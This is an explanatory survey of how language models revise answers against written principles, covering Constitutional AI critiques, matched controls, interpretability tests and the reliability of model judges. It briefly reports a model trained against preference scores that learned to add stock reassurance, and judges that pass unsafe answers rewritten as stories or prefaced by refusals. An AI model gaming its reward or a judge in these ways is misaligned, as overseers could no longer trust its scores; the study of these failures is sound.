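# What changes when a language model revises its own answer against a principle

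## How a model revises its answer, and what could change

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Because the answer is also text, the model can go on to comment on it and write another. In the simplest case, a person shows the model its answer and a principle, which is a written rule or value such as "avoid stereotypes", and asks it to write what is wrong with the answer (a critique). The person then asks for a new answer (a revision). Researchers call this process intrinsic self-correction when nobody supplies new evidence, a tool result or the correct answer from outside, and moral self-correction when the instruction is an ethical one.

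The procedure became well known through Constitutional AI, a training method that the AI company Anthropic published in December 2022. Other researchers adopted the procedure without the training. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, lists self-critique as the simplest of the methods that refine an answer without changing the model.

### One cycle, step by step

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started from a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, so it tended to comply with harmful requests. In their worked example, a user wanted to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model's first answer recommended an app called VeryEasyHack (the researchers note that the advice is made up). Their program then added a pre-written critique request to the end of the conversation, asking for the specific ways in which the last response was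 harmful, unethical or illegal, among other faults. The model's critique was that hacking into the wifi invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. The program then added a revision request for a rewrite without any such content. The revised answer called the hacking an invasion of privacy, strongly advised against it and warned of legal trouble.

In this scheme, the principle is the wording of those two requests. The researchers wrote 16 such principles and drew one at random for each round. After each round, they cut out the middle of the transcript and pasted the revision directly under the user's question. The result looks like an ordinary exchange, so it can go through the cycle again. They ran four rounds per question. The model sometimes wrote a critique where a revision was due, or the reverse, so they added worked examples of both to the prompt.

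The model's weights stay fixed while it revises its answer. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, set during training, that determine how a model turns input text into probabilities. The context, which is the text the model receives as input, grows. When the model wrote the wifi critique, its context held the question, the first answer and the critique request. By the time it wrote the revision, the context also held the critique and the revision request. Any difference between the two answers comes from the added text or from chance. *Learning without training* (2025) gives a mathematical account in which each token of context affects the output like a small, temporary change to the weights.

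The current form of the procedure runs the cycle in one go. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to draft an answer, critique it against a whole set of principles, decide whether to KEEP or REVISE it, and then give a final answer. The request includes the principles, so a company that deploys the model can supply rules that weren't used in training. Constitutional AI, by contrast, fixes its principles at training time.

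The KEEP option also lets the model leave an answer unchanged, whereas the older cycle required a rewrite every time. In an example from Bai and colleagues, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. The critique after the first revision describes the answer as perfect, but the model revises it again anyway, replacing "against the law" with "illegal" and adding a few words about the cost of groceries. Bell and colleagues still lean towards rewriting, since they chose their first training examples so that two in three ended in REVISE.

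### Five places where change can occur

In the grocery transcript, revision changed both the answer's wording and its verdict, meaning what the answer asserts, chooses or recommends. These changes are easy to confuse in a before-and-after comparison. The first revision reversed the verdict, from tips on shoplifting to advice against it and a pointer to food banks. The three later revisions kept that verdict and adjusted the tone, and one of them added a plea not to commit a crime.

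A revision can also change the written reasoning, the step-by-step text that a model produces before its final answer. Another place to look for change is the hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token on the way to its output. The model computes these from the context, so they always change when the context does. We therefore learn very little from finding that a principle "changed the hidden states", unless the change concerns something relevant to the answer. The weights are the fifth place, and they change only if someone trains the model further, for instance on its own revisions.

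In an invented example, an employer asks a model to choose between two applicants for a software support job, Ruth, who is 61, and Dan, who is 29. They have the same experience. The model recommends Dan, saying that older people struggle with new tools. Asked to revise under the principle "avoid stereotypes", it writes that both candidates are strong and that Dan is likely to adapt faster to a changing environment. The revision removes the offensive sentence but still favors Dan, and the reason may well be the same one in politer words. If the model had revised its verdict too, it would have found no reason to choose by age and proposed, for example, giving both applicants the same trial task.

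A checker that looks only for stereotyped language would pass both revisions. One that scores only the verdict would not detect if a model switched to Ruth merely because the principle hints at which answer the employer wants. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 evaluations of moral judgment in language models from 2020 to 2025 and found that all but one scored verdicts, while 33 also asked the model for a justification.

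### Why the comparison needs a matched control

A model often gives different answers when asked the same question twice, even without a principle or critique between the two attempts. The software usually picks each token by a weighted random draw, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest token. Bai and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

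Answers to the same prompt can vary even at temperature 0, where the model always outputs the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes 1,000 runs of one prompt, a request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman, on the open model Qwen3-235B. The runs produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens; then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The cause was server load, which determines how many requests the machine processes together. This affects the order in which the machine adds numbers, and the resulting rounding differences can change which token is most likely when two are nearly tied. Anyone comparing one first answer with one second answer could mistake this variation for a revision of the wording.

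Verdicts drift as well. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured the drift with a matched control, a rerun of the same transcript with a single element removed. Their transcripts contain a question, the model's answer, a line in which the user responds to that answer (usually by disputing it), and a request to answer again. The control deletes the user's line and keeps every other byte. The effect of the line is then

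effect = share of answers that change with the line − share that change without it,

averaged over the questions. On the harder items of an arithmetic test, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers with no objection from the user at all. If an uncontrolled study of those items had found 30% of answers changing after an objection, the objection itself might account for only 4 points.

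The same subtraction works for principles. What the experimenter removes or replaces decides what the difference measures:

| Rerun of the same transcript | What the difference isolates |
| --- | --- |
| "Please rewrite your answer", with no principle | The principle, apart from the request to rewrite |
| The principle and the revision request, with no critique | The written critique |
| A principle on another matter, such as "use short sentences" | The ethical content, apart from the presence of a rule |

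A bare request to rewrite is a useful control because it hints that something is wrong with the answer, and a model may change its verdict on that hint alone. Bai and colleagues ran the version without a critique, but few experiments run all three versions.

### Three tests of whether the reasoning changed

If the verdict changes more than it does in the control, the model may have applied the principle to the case, or it may have produced the answer that usually follows such a request. Three tests help distinguish these two possibilities.

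**Altering the reasons tests whether the answer depends on them.** *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses an example from school arithmetic. In a model's solution, someone with 5 apples buys 3 more, which makes 8. The researchers changed the step to 7 more, making 12, and let the model continue. The model can ignore the change and carry on with 8, point out that the problem said 3, or carry on with 12. The altered step determines what follows only in the last case. In the wifi example, a researcher could replace the critique with one that objects only to the answer's casual tone. If the revision still refuses to help with the hacking, the privacy argument in the original critique was not needed for the refusal.

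Models differ a good deal in how much the content of a critique affects their revisions. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) compared critiques that used causal reasoning with equally detailed critiques that did not, on causal questions that a model had answered wrongly. GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, repaired 55.9% of its errors with the causal critique and 34.5% with the other. GPT-5.2 repaired 93.1% and 92.1%. The newer model apparently needed only a prompt to look again, since the content of the critique made little difference.

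A model may have reasoned even if a test fails. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted mistakes in models' written reasoning and found that the models sometimes still reached the right answer, correcting the mistake in their hidden states without mentioning it in writing.

**One test of a revision is whether the new verdict carries over to related cases.** Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many faults of language models appear only when one compares answers to related questions. Some changes to a question should not affect the answer, which they write as f(g(x)) = f(x), where x is the question, f(x) is the model's answer and g is the change. Swapping Ruth's and Dan's ages is such a change. If the model recommended Dan at 29 and now recommends Ruth at 29, age determined the recommendation, even if the revision avoided mentioning it.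 Other changes should move the answer in a predictable way. For example, giving Ruth ten more years of relevant experience should shift the recommendation towards her.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) separates edits that preserve a dilemma, such as a new phrasing or a different narrator, from edits that add a consideration. A model's verdict should stay the same when an edit preserves the dilemma. If the verdict changes after an edit adds a consideration, the model may be responding reasonably to new information, or it may have yielded to rhetoric.

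The test can also use a question that the original discussion didn't cover. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) had judges read a debate about one claim and then asked them about another claim on the same topic. This design needs a baseline, since a judge might have got the second claim right before reading anything. Only 28 of the 69 evaluations that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed were of this general kind, checking whether a model's judgments were consistent across similar scenarios or repeated questions.

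**Removing the principle tests whether the change lasts.** *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) uses p(y | x, ∅) for the probability of answer y to question x with no added context, and p(y | x, c) for its probability after context c. The difference between them is the shift that the context causes. If the weights are fixed, part of the test's outcome is known in advance, because deleting all of c returns the model to p(y | x, ∅), as if the revision had never happened.

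The informative version deletes the principle, leaves the revised answer in the transcript and asks about a new case. This version also needs a control, because models tend to stick to an answer already in the transcript. Huang and Zhang planted answers there and found that models switched away from them less often than if each new answer had been sampled independently. The control should therefore contain the same revised answer in a transcript that never included the principle.

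### Reading and altering hidden states

All of these tests work on text, while interpretability research studies the computation inside a model. A model passes each token through a stack of layers. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has 36. Each layer produces a hidden state for each token, which the next layer takes as input. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the last token's final hidden state. Inside the layers, units called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, so a principle several hundred words back can affect the sentence the model is writing.

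A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from hidden states. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method and its shortcomings. A researcher could train a probe to distinguish answers that rely on a stereotype from those that don't, then apply it to revisions. Success would show that the hidden states contain this information, but not that the model uses it. For example, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, could tell from the hidden states whether a sentence raised a moral matter or another kind, such as one of etiquette. Yet when they removed the direction in the hidden states that carried this information, the models' preference for the morally better option fell by only 2 to 11% in seven of eight models.

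A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the hidden states while the model is writing, to push its behaviour one way. They commonly compute it by subtracting the average hidden state over examples without the behaviour from the average over examples with it. Steering does not always work, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that its strength varies with the concept, the prompt template and the layer. The technique matters for revision because self-correction prompts shift hidden states in directions similar to steering vectors, as Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025) report in *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*.

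Activation patching copies hidden states or other internal values from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal values, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites selected values with the saved ones. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, those values carry information about the landmark. Copying from a run that shows a behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the values are sufficient for the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether they are necessary.

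Patching can also check the result of a text edit. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave Qwen3-4B chains of lookups among invented words and asked it to write down each step. When they altered a written step, the final answer changed to the one the altered step implied in 88% of cases. When they left the text unchanged and patched in the hidden states of the altered step, the answer changed this way in 77% of cases, compared with 11% for patches at random positions. This suggests that a text edit somewhat overstates how much the model's own computation depends on the written steps, though the task was artificial and the models were small.

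Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts, so choosing the prompts is part of controlling the experiment. Liga and colleagues found features, learned patterns in the hidden states, that separated moral prompts from neutral ones. Most of these features responded to the word "morally" at the end of the prompt, and much less to what the sentence was about. Comparing transcripts with and without "avoid stereotypes" runs the same risk of finding the parts of the model that react to the word "stereotypes".

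## What the principle and the critique contribute

A model's revision could differ from its first answer because of the principle, the critique, seeing the first answer, or simply being asked to write again. Anthropic's researchers varied several of these factors in the original Constitutional AI experiments, on models much weaker than today's. Other researchers have since swapped one principle for another, given the model the principle before it answers, or tried feedback with the content removed.

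### Revisions, principles and critiques in 2022

Bai and colleagues scored answers with preference models, which learn to score answers from people's choices between pairs of them. One model learned from choices of the less harmful answer, another from choices of the more helpful one. On prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, the harmlessness score rose with each of four revisions and the helpfulness score fell. Some of that fall is welcome, since refusing to explain how to shoplift is less helpful to someone who wants to do it. When the researchers read samples, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, while the benefit of later ones was less obvious. They also warned that preference models become less reliable at high scores, so the later gains may be smaller than they look.

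The harmlessness score stayed about the same when the researchers varied the number of principles from which their program drew one for each round. This is weak evidence on whether the content of a principle matters, because many of the 16 principles were near-copies of each other. The researchers expected a larger set to make the revisions more varied, which would help in later training.

Small models' revisions scored better when the model critiqued its answer first than when it revised the answer directly. In large models, up to 52 billion parameters (weights), the critique made no noticeable difference, though according to the plot's caption, critiqued revisions were always slightly better. The 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. Its revisions were still generally less harmful than its first answers.

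### What a wrong critique can explain

The revision request already included an instruction to remove anything harmful, unethical or illegal, so a revision could improve on the first answer regardless of the critique's content, even if the faults it listed were not in the answer. Therefore, in the large models of 2022, most of the average improvement did not require the written critique.

The comparison doesn't show that critiques do nothing. An average can hide a minority of cases in which the critique pointed out something the model would have missed with the request alone, and Bai and colleagues thought critiques might help with subtle harms. Two revisions with the same score can also refuse for different reasons. And a model that writes no critique may still compute much the same criticism in its hidden states. But the comparison does weaken one of the researchers' reasons for keeping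 the critiques, that they might make the model's reasoning more transparent, because a revision may not have depended on the critique that seems to explain it.

The effect of a critique also depends on which model receives it. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) keeps the question, first answer and critique fixed but replaces the smaller model that revises with a larger one. It concludes that the same critique helps some models more than others. This fits both the 2022 difference between model sizes and the difference between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 on causal questions.

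On the causal questions, a detailed critique also helped models keep their right answers, more than it helped them repair wrong ones. Harmlessness scores would miss this benefit. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* tested models by telling them that their answers were incorrect, whether or not they were. With no further feedback, GPT-4 Turbo repaired 81.8% of its errors but gave up 30.6% of its right answers. With a detailed critique added, it repaired 89.4% and gave up 6.1%. For GPT-5.2, the critique raised repairs from 84.5% to 92.6% and cut the share of right answers given up from 30.0% to 14.3%. Each figure for right answers comes from about 49 tests, and the verdict "incorrect" came from outside the model, so this was not intrinsic self-correction. Testing critiques only on bad first answers, as Bai and colleagues did with their provocative prompts, cannot show whether critiques protect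 right ones.

### A principle given before the answer

Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, measured what a principle does without any first answer to revise. Despite the title, their prompts never show the model an answer of its own. They compared three conditions:

- The model receives only the question.
- The question comes with an instruction, such as to give an unbiased answer that doesn't rely on stereotypes.
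- The model also writes out how it might avoid bias, and then answers.

One question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a ride on Uber and asks who was uncomfortable with the phone. Nothing in the text settles this, so the right choice is "can't be determined". The researchers computed a bias score from the answers that picked a person: 1 if all of them match the stereotype, −1 if all contradict it, and 0 if they lean neither way. When the models were given only the question, the score was near zero in small models and rose to about 0.20 in large ones. At 175 billion parameters, the instruction cut the score by about 43%, and the instruction plus written reasoning cut it by about 84%. The models also stayed accurate on versions of the questions that contained the answer, so they had not switched to "can't be determined" everywhere.

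The model could only choose among three options, so these are changes in its answers, not its tone. It is less clear why the written reasoning helped so much, because the experiment has no condition with reasoning but no instruction. Ganguli and colleagues mention earlier work in which plain step-by-step reasoning made GPT-3 models' answers more stereotyped, which suggests that the topic of the reasoning mattered as well as the extra text.

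In another task, a law professor asks whether to admit a student to a class. The researchers changed only the student's race and averaged the difference

p(admit | Black) − p(admit | white)

over all students. The instruction asked for recommendations "in no way based on the race or gender of the student", so a model that followed it would score zero. The 175-billion-parameter model scored −3 percentage points with the question alone and +7 with the instruction and written reasoning. It had overcorrected. The result also depended on how long the model had trained on human preferences. Under the same instruction, without written reasoning, the model favoured white students by 15 points early in that training and Black students by 10 points at the end, passing through zero on the way. Ganguli and colleagues note that favouring Black students may be desirable where a decision is meant to correct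 past injustice. But it isn't what the instruction asked for. The instruction seems to have pushed the verdict in the direction that people associate with fairness, and training determined how far it went.

In their third task, a model filled in a missing pronoun, for example in a sentence about a nurse whose shift is ending. Without instructions, the correlation between the model's probability of a female pronoun and the share of women in the occupation was about 0.6. When instructed to avoid gender stereotypes, the largest model mostly chose "their", and the correlation fell to about 0. The correlation rose to nearly 1 when the model was instructed to match employment statistics, but that prompt also included the percentage for each occupation, so the model only had to match a number. The researchers took no position on which standard was better. The model followed both, so its compliance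 with a principle doesn't show that it would judge the principle to be right.

Later tests of fairness instructions have been much less encouraging. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) tried several on Gemma and LLaMA, two families of open models, in admissions and hiring. In hiring, a plain instruction not to discriminate more than doubled the measured bias. Some wordings appeared to reduce bias, but only because the model accepted too few applicants to be useful. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested models including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. They found that anti-bias prompts which work in simple tests fail once the prompt contains realistic details such as a company's name, a description of its culture and a rule to accept only the top 10%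 of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that five models favoured women in a Japanese hiring task, and that an instruction to disregard gender did not reduce the bias in any of them. Removing the candidates' names removed nearly all of it. An instruction leaves the information in the context, where it can still affect the result. The same is true of a revision. When a model revises its recommendation of Dan over Ruth to "avoid stereotypes", both candidates' ages are still in the transcript.

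### Whether the choice of principle matters

Because the 16 principles of 2022 overlapped so much, a better test is to give the model rules with different priorities. In *MedConstBench*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put one of three ethical texts, or none, before medical questions and compared the first answers of ten open models. Other models scored the answers from 0 to 2 on respect for the patient's autonomy, avoidance of harm, benefit to the patient, and justice. Guidance from the World Health Organization (WHO), which stresses autonomy and equal access, mostly raised the scores for autonomy and justice. On clinical dilemmas, it raised Yi-1.5-34B's justice score from 1.36 to 1.70, while a short "first, do no harm" prompt lowered it to 1.27. The scores therefore depended on what the rules said, as well as on whether the model was given any. The effect also varied by model. The WHO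 text worked best for eight of the ten on these dilemmas, but it lowered Llama-3-8B's overall score from 1.57 to 1.25.

The scoring limits what one can conclude about verdicts. An answer gets 2 points for meeting a criterion explicitly and 1 for meeting it only implicitly. A text about equal access could therefore raise the justice score just by getting models to mention equal access, even if their medical recommendations stayed the same.

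Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026), in *Statutory AI*, compared specific rules with general ones in actual revisions. Their specific rules were articles of the French penal code. A model first sorted each prompt into a theme, such as fraud, discrimination or disclosure of confidential information. The model under test answered, received the articles for that theme, wrote a critique saying whether its answer could lead to a violation, and revised the answer once. For comparison, the same model went through four rounds of the 2022 procedure with its general principles. The researchers used 1,000 adversarial prompts, and GPT-5 judged which answers were harmful:

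| Model | First answers judged harmful | After revision by general principles | After revision by penal articles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |

Both procedures removed most of the harm, and the penal articles did better with every model. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced the same ranking.

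The experiment can't show that legal detail was the reason, because the two versions also differed in other ways. The legal version's revision request forbade harmful content "even in a fictional or creative context", which directly addresses prompts that hide a request inside a story. It also required a polite, kind and empathetic tone, because early legal revisions had seemed almost rude. Only the general version included worked examples. The legal articles always fitted the prompt's theme, while the 2022 procedure draws its principles at random, so relevance may have mattered more than legal detail. Delage and colleagues ask whether the name of the theme would work as well as the full article. Testing both sets of principles with the same revision request would resolve much of this uncertainty.

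A critique that cites an article may also apply it badly. *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (Gubelmann and Hongler, 2026) tested 19 models on constitutional law questions. The models labelled fewer than 70% of the items correctly, and logically irrelevant features of the arguments heavily influenced their answers. The harm scores for Statutory AI would not reveal such mistakes, because a refusal counts as harmless whether or not the legal reasoning behind it is sound.

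### What checking the answer adds to the principle

If the model sees the principles before it first answers, critique and revision may add nothing. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) tested this before the group trained models to do the checking themselves. The model first answers with the whole list of principles in its prompt, then rates its answer from 1 to 5 on each principle. If any rating is below 3, it writes a critique and a revision in one go. Otherwise, it keeps the first answer.

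The researchers chose principles that the models' developers were unlikely to have trained for, such as avoiding anthropocentrism or including a historical parallel from a non-Western context. GPT-4.1 judged how often answers violated a principle. On one set of prompts, violations fell from 47.3% to 13.3% for Claude Haiku 3.5, from 7.7% to 3.5% for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 4.0% to 2.9% for Mistral 7B. On another set, with different principles, they fell from 16.9% to 6.0%, from 10.4% to 2.0%, and from 13.8% to 7.7%, respectively. The models already had the principles when they wrote their first answers, so the improvement must come from the later steps, which include the ratings, the critique and the second attempt. The main experiments have no version that drops only the critique, so whether the critique itself helps, which Bai and colleagues asked in 2022, remains open for these newer models.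 Within the GPT-4.1 family, the smallest model gained the most from the whole procedure, which resembles the older result for critiques.

Checking can also make answers worse when there is little to fix. Bell and colleagues compared Reflect with a more compute-intensive critique-and-revision method. On the unusual principles, that method reduced GPT-4.1-mini's violations further than Reflect did, to 1.4%. On a plain list of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which the model already followed, it raised violations from 0.27% to over 0.5%. Reflect, which skips revision when the ratings are good enough, left them at 0.20%. With rates this low, the difference could be chance, but it is consistent with needless rewriting introducing new faults.

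They also replaced "harmlessness" in that list with "harmfulness". This made the answers more combative, but they found on inspection that the model still did not comply with the truly harmful requests.

In weaker models, revision can fail because the model doesn't critique its first answer well. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Phan (2025) took four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and removed the direction in their hidden states that produces refusals, so that any refusal after revision would be due to the procedure. Each model answered 90 harmful prompts, then critiqued and revised each answer once. The two models based on Llama improved most. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 improved little, mostly because their critiques missed the harm. Some critiques even suggested ways to improve a harmful answer.

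Llama-3.1, by contrast, often identified the problem in its critique, but its revision kept the harmful content and added warnings. The revision request included an instruction to refuse harmful questions, so a correct critique and an explicit instruction were not enough in these cases. The failures of Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 are harder to interpret. A bad critique may have misled the model, or the model may have been equally unable to recognize the harm when revising. An additional run without critiques would help distinguish these explanations.

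### Separating a critique's content from its form

A run without critiques is an imperfect control, because deleting a critique removes several hundred words of text, a list of faults and the general impression that something is wrong, along with what the critique says. Medicine deals with a similar problem by giving the control group a placebo. İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, did this for feedback on computer code. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters got four new attempts at each of 40 programming tasks it had failed, with different feedback in the prompt. The right-hand column gives a rough equivalent for the wifi critique.

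| Feedback in the prompt | Tasks solved, out of 40 | Equivalent for an ethical critique |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts about the errors in this task, from a program that learned as it went | 10 | The model's critique of its wifi answer |
| The same layout, with the facts replaced by empty filler | 12 | A critique with the same headings and no specific objection |
| Facts about the errors in another task | 8 | A critique of the shoplifting answer |
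| Baseline: the feedback program with its learning switched off | 7 | A bare request to revise |

İşcan set two conditions in advance. Real error facts had to beat the baseline by at least 3 tasks, to show that the feedback did anything, and each placebo by at least 5, to show that its content was responsible. The margin for each comparison is

margin = tasks solved only with the real facts − tasks solved only with the alternative.

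Each comparison depends only on the tasks that one version solved and the other failed. The version with real facts solved 3 more tasks than the baseline, so a study with only these two versions might have reported that error facts help. But it solved 2 fewer than the version with empty filler. Compared with the mismatched facts, it solved 4 tasks that the other version failed and failed 2 that the other solved. If the two were equally good, a split at least that favourable to the real facts would happen by chance about a third of the time (22/64). The experiment is too small to show that content made no difference, but it does show how easily one could credit the content with a gain that empty filler also produces.

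The content of feedback can make a difference in this kind of test. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) reports an earlier experiment with 290 failed tasks and three small models. The models solved 26 tasks when they saw their failed code and facts from running it, but only 11 when they saw the same code with generic bullet points. They solved 8 when they saw only the failed code, and 26 when they started afresh without the code or any feedback. Seeing the failed code apparently hurt the models' performance, and good feedback roughly offset that effect.

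This suggests another control for ethical revision, in which the model gets the principle and the question again but not its first answer. If the new answers are as good as the revisions, the model gained nothing from rereading its first answer. None of the experiments on ethical revision described above includes this control or an empty critique. The code results may not carry over, because the models were tiny and the useful facts came from running the program, while an ethical critique usually can't draw on a test like that.

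*Constitutional adapters* (2026) describes a control document about "careful work" for a training experiment. Its material leaves out conflicts between people so that it doesn't teach ethics by accident. The stock opening "This assistant" appeared in 60% of the control texts but only 11% of the ethical texts, so the researchers capped it at 11%.

### Whether the judges reward tone

Most of these results depend on a model that scores the answers, and a revision usually sounds more responsible than the first answer. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) explains why that could mislead a judge. Models tend to apologise when they refuse unsafe requests and often end refusals by offering to help with something else, while safe answers about contested facts often cite sources. A judge may have learned to treat these features as signs of safety. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested judges on answers that a model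 had rewritten as stories without changing their meaning. The share of unsafe answers that one judge passed as safe rose by 24 percentage points, while human judgments barely changed. The problem varies a lot between judges. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that most judges barely changed their verdicts when only the wording around an answer changed. But when a short refusal preceded the same harmful text, GPT-4o-mini reversed about a fifth of its correct "unsafe" verdicts. An instruction to ignore tone cut that effect to roughly a tenth. Changes of tone alone reversed at most about 2% of verdicts, even with the vulnerable judges.

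The objection applies to each revision study to a different degree. Bai and colleagues suspected that their preference models rewarded evasive answers because the people who supplied the comparisons had probably favoured them. When they later trained a model for too long against such scores, it began to add stock reassurance, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". In the Statutory AI experiment, the judges often praised the references to law, and only the legal version had instructions to be kind. Bell and colleagues think that their judge probably favoured answers that list each principle. They checked it against 50 people, and it agreed with them on whether an answer violated a principle 81% to 89% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. That makes a gross error unlikely, but people may share any preference the judge has for answers that name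 the principles, so the check doesn't rule one out.

Tone can't explain all of these results. The bias and admissions results of Ganguli and colleagues come from multiple-choice answers and probabilities, which have no tone. Bai and colleagues also read the revisions themselves and found that most of the harmful content was gone. The doubt about tone is greatest where answers were mostly judged acceptable to begin with and their scores rose anyway. Bell and colleagues trained models to critique and revise, and these models' answers beat those of models merely prompted to do so in 67% to 87% of comparisons, again according to a model judge. On adversarial prompts, the trained models refused about as often as before, but more of their refusals cited a principle, gave an explanation and offered an alternative.

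A direct check would be to have the judge score the first answer, the revision, and a version of the first answer rewritten in the revision's tone with its content unchanged. If the rewritten version scores as well as the revision, the judge is rewarding tone. Llama-3.1's revisions added warnings but kept the harmful content, so a simpler check for them would be whether a reader could follow the instructions and do the harm.

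## Whether the model finds the fault in its own answer

To revise an answer for a reason, a model has to detect that something is wrong, locate the sentence or step at fault, and repair it. Any of these can fail while the others succeed. In Chacón Menke and Phan's test, for example, Llama-3.1 often detected the harm in its answer but failed to repair it.

The wording of the request affects how much of the fault-finding the model has to do. In the wifi example, the model was asked in what ways the answer was harmful, which presupposes that it was. The models that Bell and colleagues trained had to choose between KEEP and REVISE, so they had to detect any fault themselves.

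Researchers have mostly used arithmetic and logic puzzles to study whether a model can find faults in its own answers, because they can confirm errors with an answer key or a program. Ethical faults are harder to confirm, and some of the results may not apply to them.

### Detection, location and repair

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle and marked the first wrong step in each. In one solution, which sorts four words alphabetically, the fourth step leaves out "hypochlorite", but the final answer lists all four words in the right order. Checking only the final answer would miss the mistake.

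The researchers then asked five models to name the first wrong step in each solution or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% correct. PaLM 2, which had written the solutions, got at most 24.7% correct. People with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were.

In a separate test of repair, a program cut off PaLM 2's solution just before the mistake and had the model rewrite the next step, up to eight times, until it differed from the original. The model then finished the solution. Depending on the puzzle, 18% to 44% of wrong answers became right, compared with 5% to 22% when the program picked the step at random.

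Tyen and colleagues concluded that finding mistakes was the main bottleneck. The comparison with random steps supports this, but PaLM 2 never saw its mistake or a description of it while repairing its answer. The experiment shows that the model could often write a better step when forced to write a different one, but not whether it could have used a critique. Even with the mistake's true location, more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong.

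*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured the abilities on three models' own errors in 500 school mathematics problems. The models were all old by then. In the last column, the model also received its own guess at which step was wrong.

| Model | Right at first | Errors | Detected | Repaired when asked to check | Repaired with a guessed location |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
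| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 17 (56.7%) | 5 (16.7%) | 8 (26.7%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 137 (81.5%) | 45 (26.8%) | 26 (15.5%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 15 (10.1%) | 43 (29.1%) | 19 (12.8%) |

Claude repaired more errors than it detected. This is possible because a model can solve the problem again without deciding that its answer was wrong. Likewise, a model revising an answer on ethical grounds could drop a stereotype it never identified. The detection figures are hard to interpret because Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution incorrect would score 100%.

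DeepSeek, the strongest model, repaired the smallest share of its errors. Li attributes this to stronger models making fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, while weaker models make more calculation slips, which are easier to fix. The evidence is thin. If DeepSeek had repaired three more errors, it would have matched GPT-3.5, and the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both other models. When given the guessed error locations, DeepSeek did repair three more and did better than the other two. Li writes that these hints hurt all the models, but the table shows that they hurt only two. The models also classified their own errors as deep or shallow, even though one of them, Claude, had detected only a tenth of its errors.

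Part of the claim may still be true, because a model that gets 94% of the problems right has presumably failed on the harder ones, and errors on harder problems are harder to fix. But then the difficulty of the problems would explain the low repair rate, and stronger models need not make a different kind of error. Comparing the three models on problems they all got wrong would help separate these explanations.

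### The same error in someone else's turn

A model may miss an error in its own answer because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it or because it doesn't apply what it knows. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 did 36% worse at critiquing its own reasoning than at critiquing the reasoning of similar models. Either cause could produce this gap, since a model tends to make errors where it knows least.

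Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by planting the same error in different places. Chat models receive a conversation as one long text, with markers that show whose turn it is. In one condition, the user asks for 1 + 1, the model's turn begins with "The answer is 3", and the model continues from there. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies. If the model corrects the user's error but not its own, it had the knowledge and did not use it. Tsui's measure is

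blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's turn ÷ share corrected in the user's turn).

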